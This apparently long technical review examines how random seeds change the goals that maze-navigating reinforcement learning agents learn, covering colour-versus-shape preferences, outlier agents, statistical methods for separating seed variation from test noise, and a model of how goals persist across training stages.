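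*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of additive score, with a value for each colour and each shape, to predict the choices of its own maze agents. For the yellow-line agents, the additive score is only a possible explanation, since three adjustable numbers per agent can fit many patterns. Agent-8894, one of the more unusual agents, does seem to respond to shape. It comes from the black-background group and prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In the additive model, these preferences require s > g > r. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise suggest that this agent may have learned to detect the shape and also prefers green, but less strongly.

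A negative r could also produce a preference for the green line. An agent that steers away from red would avoid the yellow gem, because yellow contains red, and would take the green line even if it didn't respond to shape. A test with a green line and a green gem would separate these possibilities, because the two objects differ only in shape. The published tests of the yellow-line agents don't include this comparison. They pair the lines with a yellow or black gem, or with lines of other colours.

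Another experiment in the paper's appendix is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralisation. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, which have the same value in the red channel. Roughly half the agents went for the line and half for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek write that they do not know how to explain this.

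Under the additive model, the yellow line scores r + g + s and the red gem scores r, so an agent would prefer the line if g + s is positive and the gem if it is negative. These agents never encountered a green object during training, so training did not directly push g up or down, and its value probably depends on the starting weights and on whatever the agent learned from the green in the walls and the mouse. There is some evidence that g is negative in many of them. When the choice was between a red line and a green or blue one, agents chose the red line in more than 80% of levels, which suggests they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents may be treating that line as a wall.

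If this guess is right, the seed can determine both which of two equally useful features an agent relies on and how the agent responds to a feature that training never tested. Agents that weigh several features differently would fit the results better than the choice between colour and shape presented in the paper's title.

### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. A white line appears in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to find it. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and measured its preference and capability for each pair, which gave 22 numbers per agent. They then used clustering, outlier detection and sorting to look for unusual agents.

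Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. One explanation is that it relied on the blue channel, where the white gem appears and the yellow line does not. Agent-1278 also seems to have relied on blue, because it had a very strong preference for a blue line and lost its capability when choosing between a red line and a green one. But an agent that used only the blue channel should also have chosen the white gem over the yellow line, and Agent-1278 did not do this both strongly and capably. Reliance on a single channel is therefore probably not the full explanation for at least one of these two agents.

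Other agents were unusual in different ways. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they were trained to reach over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when a maze contained two white lines, even though it had learned to reach a single white line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines.

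The list also includes Agent-6406, which slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. If real, this cycle would mean that no ranking of the colours describes the agent's choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say it is almost certainly due to chance, because all the preferences were between 45% and 50%.

The measurements of Agent-439 are precise enough to show that it behaves differently from the others, but how often such agents occur is much less certain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe outliers "on a scale of 1 in 500", but they searched 22 measures, and combinations of them, for anything unusual, without deciding in advance which behaviour would count as an outlier. A search that broad will almost always find some agent that is extreme in some respect. One case in 512 is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A fresh set of 512 agents, tested only for a capable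 preference for the white gem over the yellow line, would give a fairer estimate.

### Starting weights or training levels?

In these experiments, the seed determined both the starting weights and the training levels, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare to a person's genes and environment. Their results show that the two together can change an agent's preference, but not how much each contributes.

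If the training levels cause the variation, a designer might remove it by choosing the levels more carefully or by training on more of them. But agents trained on the same levels could still have different preferences if the starting weights are responsible.

Using separate seeds for the starting weights and the levels would show how each affects an agent's preferences. Combining ten sets of starting weights with ten sequences of levels would take 100 runs, or about 67 hours of computing at 40 minutes each. The weights would be the main cause if agents that share them had similar preferences whichever levels they trained on, and the levels would be the main cause if agents that share levels were alike. Preferences could also depend on particular combinations of weights and levels. The random actions that an agent tries during training would need their own seed.

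### Do these agents have different goals?

The agents might differ in what they can detect rather than in what they pursue. Agent-3472 may well get no signal from the green line, in which case its behaviour doesn't show that it prefers the gem. This explains Agent-3016 less convincingly, because a yellow gem and a green line have the same value in the green channel. An agent that detects the line through that channel also detects the gem, so it must be responding to some other difference between them.

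A behavioural definition of goals does not depend on whether a preference comes from perception. Langosco and colleagues already class the yellow-line experiment as "observation ambiguity", in which several visible features identify the goal in training but are separated in the test. But the cause of a preference helps predict what an agent will do next. If Agent-3472 cannot detect green, it will ignore every green object, whatever its shape. If it detects green lines but ranks yellow gems above them, it should still go to a green line that is alone in the maze. The cause also affects whether the stricter definition by Shah and colleagues applies, because that depends on how much extra training the agent would need to reach green lines.

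Another objection is that neither the yellow gem nor the green line is the object the agents learned to reach, so whether a choice is wrong depends on what the designer wanted, as in the original yellow-line test. But Agent-3472 has the wrong goal if the designer wanted lines, and Agent-3016 does if the designer wanted yellow things, so one of two equally skilful agents trained with the same setup generalises wrongly either way.

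The objection does limit what the experiment shows. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test whether agents trained from different seeds behave differently when the reward function favours one behaviour, as it does in CoinRun and the cheese maze. Their closest case is the two white-line agents that did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. The white line was the trained goal, but no yellow line had appeared in training without a reward, so even these agents had no evidence that yellow lines were unrewarded.

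The setting may also be too simple to matter. In their post, Ramanauskas and Şimşek quote with approval a reviewer who thought the paper could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant". The paper acknowledges that pure colours in one or two channels are rare in real images, and that the mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about shape. The even splits and the 1-in-500 outliers are therefore weak evidence of how often seeds would disagree in a larger system. The experiment does establish that agents with equal skill on the training task can have different preferences elsewhere, and the simplicity of the mazes made it practical to retrain enough agents to show this.

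*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes the closest later experiment, in which agents in 8 by 8 mazes learned to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original yellow-line result. The experiment was not a replication, since the network, the objects and the image size all differed. The preference for colour may therefore be specific to the earlier set-up.

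The paper also tested whether each agent's choices fit a single ranking of the objects. It used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, as in chess ratings. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This makes it less likely that preferences between unfamiliar objects are just noise, but it does not show that a retrained agent would have the same ranking.

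Each training pipeline in that study had only one seed, which the paper lists as a limitation. It argues that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for this, since training on a red object and training on a blue one are nearly mirror images. The paper's model predicts the preferences of 298 agents from their pipelines alone, using 57 shared numbers, and does better than the simpler alternatives in the paper. This would be hard if the seed largely determined the agents' preferences. But the model still makes errors, and with one agent per pipeline, these could come from seed variation or from flaws in the model. Retraining the 12 agents that had a single goal and no distracting object, with ten seeds each, would take 120 runs of 3 million steps and show how much of the error comes from the seed.

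## How to measure differences in goals between runs

Scores from retrained agents always differ a little. The difference may come partly from the goal each agent pursues, partly from its skill, and partly from which levels the test happened to include. The procedure below separates these three sources. It largely follows the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, with additions from work on classifiers, speech recognisers and image generators.

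### From trained runs to comparable scores

A researcher fixes the training recipe, trains one agent per seed, and decides beforehand which checkpoint to test, for example the last one. Every agent then plays the same new in-distribution levels. If their scores agree within a margin set in advance, any difference in goals found later is unlikely to arise because some agents learned the task badly. Agents that fail this check belong in the results as a separate group. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson et al., 2023) notes that animal researchers often exclude poor performers because they know of genes that cause the poor performance. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to discard a run.

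A score can also jump between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on language model evaluation, therefore averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints before comparing seeds. When measuring goal preference, the separate scores are also worth keeping, because an agent that switches between two goals can have the same average as one that steadily mixes them.

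The next test needs several kinds of situation that distinguish between possible goals, and every agent should again face the same ones. Agents trained with different seeds can behave alike in one kind of situation but differently in another, as the yellow-line agents did.

Capability and preference need separate scores, because a single score can mix differences in one with differences in the other. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) illustrate this problem with speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds and measured how unequally each version served different groups of speakers. For accents, they divided the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. This ratio varied greatly between seeds, but it correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate, and only 4% of its variance between seeds remained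 after they adjusted for overall accuracy. The seeds had therefore mostly changed how accurate the model was on these speakers. On their main measure, a gap between ethnic groups, 81% of the variance remained after the same adjustment.

The preference score needs correcting for accidental successes, in which an agent first steps on the object it is not aiming for. If these happen in a share a of levels, the corrected preference is q = (s − a)/(1 − 2a), where s is the raw score. With the maze study's accident rate of 20%, a raw score of 74% becomes 90%. The correction also magnifies any error in s, in this case by a factor of about 1.7 (1/0.6). Measuring a separately for each agent would be safer, because some agents may take less direct routes.

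### What a mean and a standard error conceal

The last step is to publish the score of every run, for instance as one dot per agent. Consider three invented recipes, with each agent's corrected preference for cheese over a corner:

| Recipe | Preferences of the individual agents | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five agents at 80%, five at 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| B | 3, 13, 24, 34, 45, 55, 66, 76, 87 and 97% | 50% | 10 points |
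| C | 99 agents at 80%, one at 20% | 79.4% | 0.6 points |

The standard error shows how precisely the researcher knows the mean, and doesn't directly show how the next agent will behave. Recipes A and B have the same mean and standard error, but one more agent trained with recipe A should have a clear preference one way or the other, while one trained with recipe B could do almost anything. Training 1,000 agents with recipe A would shrink the standard error to about 1 point without changing the split between agents. Recipe C's summary is more misleading, because "79.4%, give or take 0.6" suggests that the agents all behave alike.

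*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a similar case. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. The mean, 73.8, is more than two points from every score. The weakest model omitted the requested answer format in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and did much worse at logic. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as an occasional failure, but three runs are too few to estimate how often it happens.

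In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on image classifiers and time-series forecasting models. The scores were often not normally distributed, and the forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the classifiers. Among the classifiers, average performance did not predict how consistent the runs were. The study measured performance, so its results show how misleading a mean can be, but not whether goals differed between runs.

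Even a full list of scores can miss a difference between agents, because two agents that both score 50% may choose differently on most levels. Comparing their choices level by level reveals this. Two agents that follow the same rule will agree on almost every level, two that follow opposite rules will agree on almost none, and two that choose at random will agree on about half.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) examines how strongly a classifier favours one answer over the other. It compares the distribution of these values in one run with the average distribution over many runs. Two classifiers can have equal accuracy and still differ on this measure. The comparison ignores which value belongs to which input, so it could miss the difference between two agents that prefer the gem in opposite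 halves of the levels. It therefore works best alongside the level-by-level check.

### Separating seed variation from test noise

Suppose agent i would reach the cheese first in a share pᵢ of all possible levels. A test on n levels estimates pᵢ with an error whose variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Across agents, the two kinds of spread add up:

observed variance ≈ variance between seeds + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is a typical agent's preference. With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the noise term is 0.00016, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. At this n, a gap between one agent at 50% and another at 80% is about 15 times the standard error of the difference, too large to be sampling noise.

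Small tests can make identical agents look different. If ten agents all have a true preference of 80% and each is tested on 20 levels, the highest and lowest measured preferences will typically differ by 25 to 30 points. Subtracting the variance due to sampling noise from the observed variance corrects for this. For example, if agents tested on 100 levels have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed variance is 0.0025, of which noise accounts for 0.0016. The remaining 0.0009 corresponds to a standard deviation between seeds of 3 points.

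The formula somewhat overstates the noise when all agents face the same levels. In some mazes the cheese is right beside the mouse and nearly every agent gets it, so these levels add almost nothing to the spread. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that the formula gave a variance about 2.5 times too high for a set of image classifiers. A better estimate is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all test items, divided by n², where εᵢ is the share of runs that fail on item i and n is the number of items.

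### The case that most seed differences are noise

Jordan used this better estimate to argue that differences between seeds on ordinary test sets are almost entirely noise. In the main experiment, Jordan trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42% and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking the best-scoring seed would have brought almost no improvement in accuracy on new images.

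The networks' errors on different images were also close to independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would be expected to get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

Jordan proves that the variance between runs in true error (error over the whole distribution from which the test set is drawn) equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly drawn examples. If errors on different examples are nearly independent, the runs must therefore be nearly equal in quality. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation was 0.033 points for true accuracy, compared with 0.15 points for accuracy on the test set. Runs that stopped after only four passes through the training data differed more in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points. This is another reason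 to check that agents have finished learning before comparing their goals.

The theorem also explains why a difference in goals should be easy to tell from noise. A mouse that heads for the corner misses the cheese on nearly every level where the cheese is far from its route. Because these failures occur together, the covariance is large. Jordan's split-half test also applies here. If the agents that prefer the gem on one half of the distinguishing levels also prefer it on the other half, the difference between agents is real.

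Under distribution shift, Jordan's own conclusion reverses. Jordan trained 1,000 larger classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on several test sets:

| Test set | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
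| ObjectNet, shifted | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, shifted | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, shifted | 0.257 points |

One distinguishing test is a poor substitute for another, because runs that did well on one shifted set generally did not do well on another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, but even there accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other.

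A quarter of a point is much smaller than the 60-point gap between opposite preferences in the mazes. But Jordan measured accuracy on broad collections of images, few of which were chosen to separate two particular rules. The study gives strong reason to doubt that a small difference between seeds on an in-distribution test is real, but it gives no reason to expect seeds to agree on other tests. Jordan also found real differences in quality between runs on an ordinary test set when training was unstable, as in fine-tuning the language model BERT-large.

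Later work supports the exception for shifted data. The error rates of the six speech models of Ginjala and colleagues differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training. On Common Voice, a different set of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first test did worst on the second. A larger test reduces noise but does not remove real differences between models. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances and balanced the groups, the confidence interval for test noise became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219.

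There is also evidence that Jordan's result does not extend to every in-distribution measure. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored ten batches of images from each resulting model. Their score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how closely a batch of generated images statistically resembles real ones. Its standard deviation was 0.44 between training runs and 0.14 between batches from the same run. Generating more images would reduce only the variation between batches. The spread between runs was small, at about 1.3% of the mean score.

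### How many runs are enough

Testing one agent on more levels improves the estimate of that agent's preference, but estimating more accurately how often a training recipe produces agents with that preference requires more training runs.

A single case in 512 runs, such as Agent-439, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. The broad search that found the case adds further uncertainty.

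When no run has shown a behaviour, it is useful to report the highest rate that is still plausible given the results. If each run of a recipe produces the behaviour with probability r, the probability that none of n independent runs shows it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The middle column below gives the value of r at which this probability is 5%. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the n runs shows the behaviour when the true rate is 1 in 512.

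| Number of runs | Highest plausible rate if no run shows the behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1-in-512 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 18% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1,530 | 0.2% | 95% |

Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across ten seeds. By this calculation, up to about a quarter of agents trained with the same recipes could still behave differently. With five seeds, all consistent, the upper limit would be nearly half.

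One graphics processor would take about six weeks to complete 1,530 runs in the simplified maze, at 40 minutes each, and seven years in the original maze, at 40 hours each.

Detecting a common behaviour takes fewer runs than detecting a rare one. If half of a recipe's agents prefer each object, five runs will all produce the same preference only about 6% of the time, so five are usually enough to reveal the split. Measuring the split precisely takes more runs. A result of five agents out of ten is compatible with a true share between 19% and 81%, and 50 out of 100 with a share between 40% and 60%.

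Comparing two recipes calls for a power analysis, which works out how many runs will probably reveal a difference of a given size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ in means at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Preferences can vary much more than benchmark scores. For a recipe that splits evenly between 20% and 80%, σ is 30 points, and detecting a 20-point change in the mean would take about 47 runs per recipe.

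The formula needs an estimate of σ, and an estimate from only a few runs is unreliable. With three runs, assuming the results are normally distributed, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. Ginjala and colleagues say that the seed requirements they calculated from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Most published advice gives no universal number of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed enough for a t-test to give p = 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. The paper recommends no fixed number of runs and suggests power analysis. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to do a power analysis for reinforcement learning and warn that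 it can mislead when the data violate the assumptions of the statistical test. Runs whose results form two separate clusters violate the usual assumption of a normal distribution. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs almost always too few, and say that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is skewed.

Most studies of performance use three to ten runs, according to Coakley and Gundersen. That many runs can reveal a common difference in goals but cannot rule out a rare one.

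### Separating the sources of randomness

A single seed usually controls several sources of randomness, such as the starting weights and the data order. To see what each contributes, researchers give each source its own seed, vary one while holding the rest fixed, and compare the resulting spread with the spread when all of them vary. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources as possible to estimate performance reliably. This is also the right choice for measuring a training recipe's total seed variation.

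Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time when training their image generator. Varying only the noise that training adds to the images produced 77% of the full standard deviation between runs. Varying only the starting weights produced 67%, and varying only the data order produced 51%. Adding the three variances would give a standard deviation of 0.50, more than the observed 0.44, so these figures can't be read as shares of the total. Removing one source would therefore reduce the spread by less than its separate figure suggests.

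In Jordan's longer CIFAR-10 runs, varying only the starting weights gave almost the same standard deviation in accuracy (0.158 points) as varying every source of randomness (0.160 points). Jordan also trained pairs of networks from the same seed after multiplying one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Jordan concludes that training is so sensitive to small changes that almost none of the variation can be attributed to any particular source.

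If maze agents' preferences work the same way, changing either the starting weights or the levels alone would produce all the variation, so it can't be attributed to just one of them. This may not hold for every goal. In the version of Cheese on a Dish where the dish and the cheese have identical inputs throughout training, a consistent preference can come only from the starting weights.

Hardware adds some randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors may sum numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that researchers can only switch this effect on or off, and that switching it off reduced speed by about 15% with the software library it examined. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated runs on ordinary processors ended with identical weights,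 while runs on specialised hardware still differed.

To measure the effect of hardware alone, Dufour and colleagues retrained their generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the score between runs was only 0.047, which was less than the noise from generating a new batch of images. A maze researcher could run the same control by retraining one agent repeatedly from the same seed and checking whether its preference changes.

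Another option is to switch off one source of randomness and measure how much the runs still differ. Ginjala and colleagues began every run from the same trained weights, so their seed controlled only the data order and dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. When they turned dropout off, 78% of the standard deviation between seeds remained on their main measure. Data order is the most likely cause of the remaining variation, but they do not name it as the only cause because they did not control the hardware.

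Varying one source of randomness at a time is harder in reinforcement learning. An agent with different starting weights takes different actions, and so sees different data even on the same sequence of levels. Differences between runs that vary only the starting weights therefore partly reflect differences in data. Training every agent on the same recorded games would remove that part, but it would also change the training method, and perhaps the goals the agents learn.

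## How goals form and change during training

The final scores of two agents can show that they pursue different goals, but not when their goals diverged or whether either agent pursued another goal earlier in training. To investigate this, researchers change the order in which an agent learns its goals, or save checkpoints during a run and test each one in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour.

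### Training on one goal and then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one object and then trained copies of them to reach another. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. There are 12 possible goals, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

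Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. Their main comparisons used these 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents. Further training pipelines, which included a distractor (a second object that has no effect on reward), brought the total to 298 agents.

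Each test maze held two objects. Adding the colour green and two new shapes gave 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarised each agent's choices with the chess-style ratings mentioned earlier, called Elo scores. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted share of episodes in which the agent reaches A rather than B is

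1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, the agent should choose it about 76% of the time, and if A leads by 400 points, about 91%. Reaching neither object is also scored as an option, with its score set at zero, so an agent usually ignores an object with a negative score. Most objects had negative scores on average, although agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more objects.

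The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, excluding pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes per pair, a gap that small could easily be noise, so the accuracy figure applies only to an agent's clear preferences.

### Old goals persist and can block new ones

Goals from the first stage usually persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal had a much higher final score than in matched pipelines whose first goal had a different feature instead.

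This persistence is less surprising given that the second-stage mazes in these pipelines contained only the new goal, so an agent never lost reward by preferring blue diamonds. The result shows that a goal can survive later training that doesn't test it, but leaves open whether the goal would survive training that penalised it.

An existing goal can also stop a new one from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent could already find the new goal by its colour, so training put little pressure on it to value the shape, as Hebbar and Hubinger's account of path dependence would predict. In some pipelines where the old and new goals shared a feature, the training reward did not drop when the goal changed.

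The order of training can matter when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young found that agents often valued the cross shape much less when it appeared in the second goal than in the first. When the goals shared no feature, they saw no strong effect of order.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their method for predicting preferences from the training pipeline latent policy gradients. It does not look inside the agent's network, which has 4.8 million weights. Instead, it simulates how ten numbers would change over the same sequence of goals. It works as follows:

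1. Ten numbers, written φ, describe each object. There is one for each of the four colours and six shapes, equal to 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not.
2. Ten other numbers, the latent variables w, describe the agent. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where S is a 10-by-10 grid of numbers called the saliency matrix. Values are linear in the features, so an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The entries on the diagonal of S determine how quickly each feature gains value, and the others allow training on one feature to change the value of another.
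3. The values determine the agent's choices. If objects a and b are both in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. The simulated training has only the goal in the maze, unless the pipeline included a distractor. The agent reaches the goal with probability p = exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1). Each of 100 small steps changes w in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). Here h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is and is largest at p = 0.5, and the number τ determines how much this uncertainty counts.
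5. If there is a second stage, it starts from the w that the first stage produced.

The change in w at each step is proportional to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The first factor becomes zero when v = 1/τ, so each stage moves the value of its goal towards 1/τ and stops there.

The model's 57 shared numbers are τ, a common starting value for w, and 55 entries of S. Brown and Young fitted them by rerunning the simulation with different values until the predicted choices matched the observed ones as closely as possible.

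### An example with two features

Suppose only redness and the cross shape matter. A red disc has the first feature, a white cross has the second, and a red cross has both. Let S be diagonal, with entries 1 for red and 2 for cross. Let τ be 0.4, so each stage raises the value of its goal to 2.5, and let w start at (0, 0).

The value of a red cross is w₁ + 2w₂. Training on it moves w in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (0.5, 1), where red contributes 0.5 to the value and the cross shape contributes 2. The shape's saliency is twice the colour's, so w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁ and each unit of w₂ adds twice as much value. Together, these effects make the shape contribute four times as much as the colour.

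If training instead begins with a red disc, w moves to (2.5, 0). The red cross is then already worth 2.5 because it is red, so a second stage on the red cross changes nothing and the cross shape never gains value. If the red cross comes first, that stage ends at (0.5, 1), and the red disc stage then raises w₁ to 2.5 and leaves w₂ at 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Chooses red disc over white cross |
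|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| Red disc, then red cross | 2.5 | 0 | 92% |
| Red cross, then red disc | 2.5 | 2 | 62% |

The last column covers only episodes in which the agent reaches one of the two objects. The agents in the top two rows both reach a red cross 92% of the time when it is alone in the maze. But they have opposite preferences between a red disc and a white cross, because one of them had trained on red discs first.

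Brown and Young interpret this process geometrically. On a graph with axes w₁ and w₂, the points at which a red cross is worth 2.5 form a straight line. Training on the red cross projects w onto that line, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on it. The next stage projects the result onto the line for its own goal. With ten latent variables, each line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with nine dimensions.

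If S is diagonal, two stages whose goals share no feature move w in perpendicular directions, so both goals persist and the order of the stages makes no difference. A distractor complicates this because training also lowers its value. The projections are exact only if there are no distractors and each stage continues until the value of its goal stops changing.

### How much history explains

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler alternatives. They measured error as the average KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares.

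| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Including the first stage improved the predictions considerably, but including the order of the stages hardly helped. Order mattered more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the model only to single-stage agents and then used it to predict the two-stage ones. The error was 0.185 with order and 0.202 without it. They conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not capture these effects fully.

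The bottom row of the table uses each agent's own test results, so it includes any effect of chance on that agent's ranking. Latent policy gradients, which use only the pipeline, improve on equal probabilities by about 79% as much as these individual results do. Roughly speaking, seed variation and flaws in the model together account for the remaining fifth.

With only one seed per pipeline, nobody can tell how much of an agent's preference comes from chance. If the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red to diamonds, another seed might have reversed that preference. Even if the average fit is good, the seed could matter a great deal in a few pipelines.

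The 96 two-stage agents are also not fully independent, because they all started as copies of the same 12 first-stage agents. If the blue-diamond agent happened to value blue unusually highly, its eight copies started with that preference too, and the 57 fitted numbers may partly reflect chance preferences like this. Averages over many pipelines are still good evidence that early goals persist, but they don't show how reliably a given pair of goals produces a given preference.

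Repeating only part of a training pipeline would help show which stage makes seeds differ. A researcher could train ten copies of one first-stage agent on the same second goal, each with a different seed. Any differences between the copies would come from chance in the second stage. Repeating the whole pipeline ten times with different seeds would add the chance in the first stage.

### Does shape matter more than colour?

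The finding that shape mattered more than colour, in contrast to the yellow-line agents, holds only on average. The fitted model does not rank every shape above every colour. These are its strengths for the seven features that appeared in training goals, where a higher number means that a feature gains value faster:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
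| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Red and blue are both stronger than diamond. The individual agents followed the same pattern. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black also lowers the average for colour, probably because it does little to make an object stand out against the black walls.

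The two sets of results may be compatible because the experiments used different objects. A yellow object appears in two colour channels, whereas Brown and Young's red and blue objects appear in one each. A line or a gem may also be harder for a network to recognise than a cross.

The seed may matter here too. Brown and Young note that their result agrees with earlier work on image networks, including *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Ritter and colleagues showed photograph classifiers an object with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and checked which of the two the network treated as more similar to it. One classifier chose the shape match 68% of the time on their main set of images. But the strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed, and it fluctuated during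 training even though the networks classified photographs almost equally well.

### Language rules that change while test scores stay flat

The clearest evidence of changes within a run comes from small language models that learn grammar. These models learn rules rather than goals, but the same problem arises because two rules fit the training data equally well. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models with a 72-word vocabulary to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can learn the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, or the correct, hierarchical rule, which moves the main auxiliary.

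Every question in training fits both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule, so a model that follows either one scores 100% on the in-distribution test. The out-of-distribution test uses sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the hierarchical rule gives the correct question. On this test, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

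Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds for 300,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. In-distribution accuracy was stable and consistent across seeds. In every plotted run on the original training data, out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 0% around the time training error stopped improving, which means the model followed the linear rule. This accuracy later rose, but in many runs it swung widely from one checkpoint to the next, and some runs were still unstable at the end of training.

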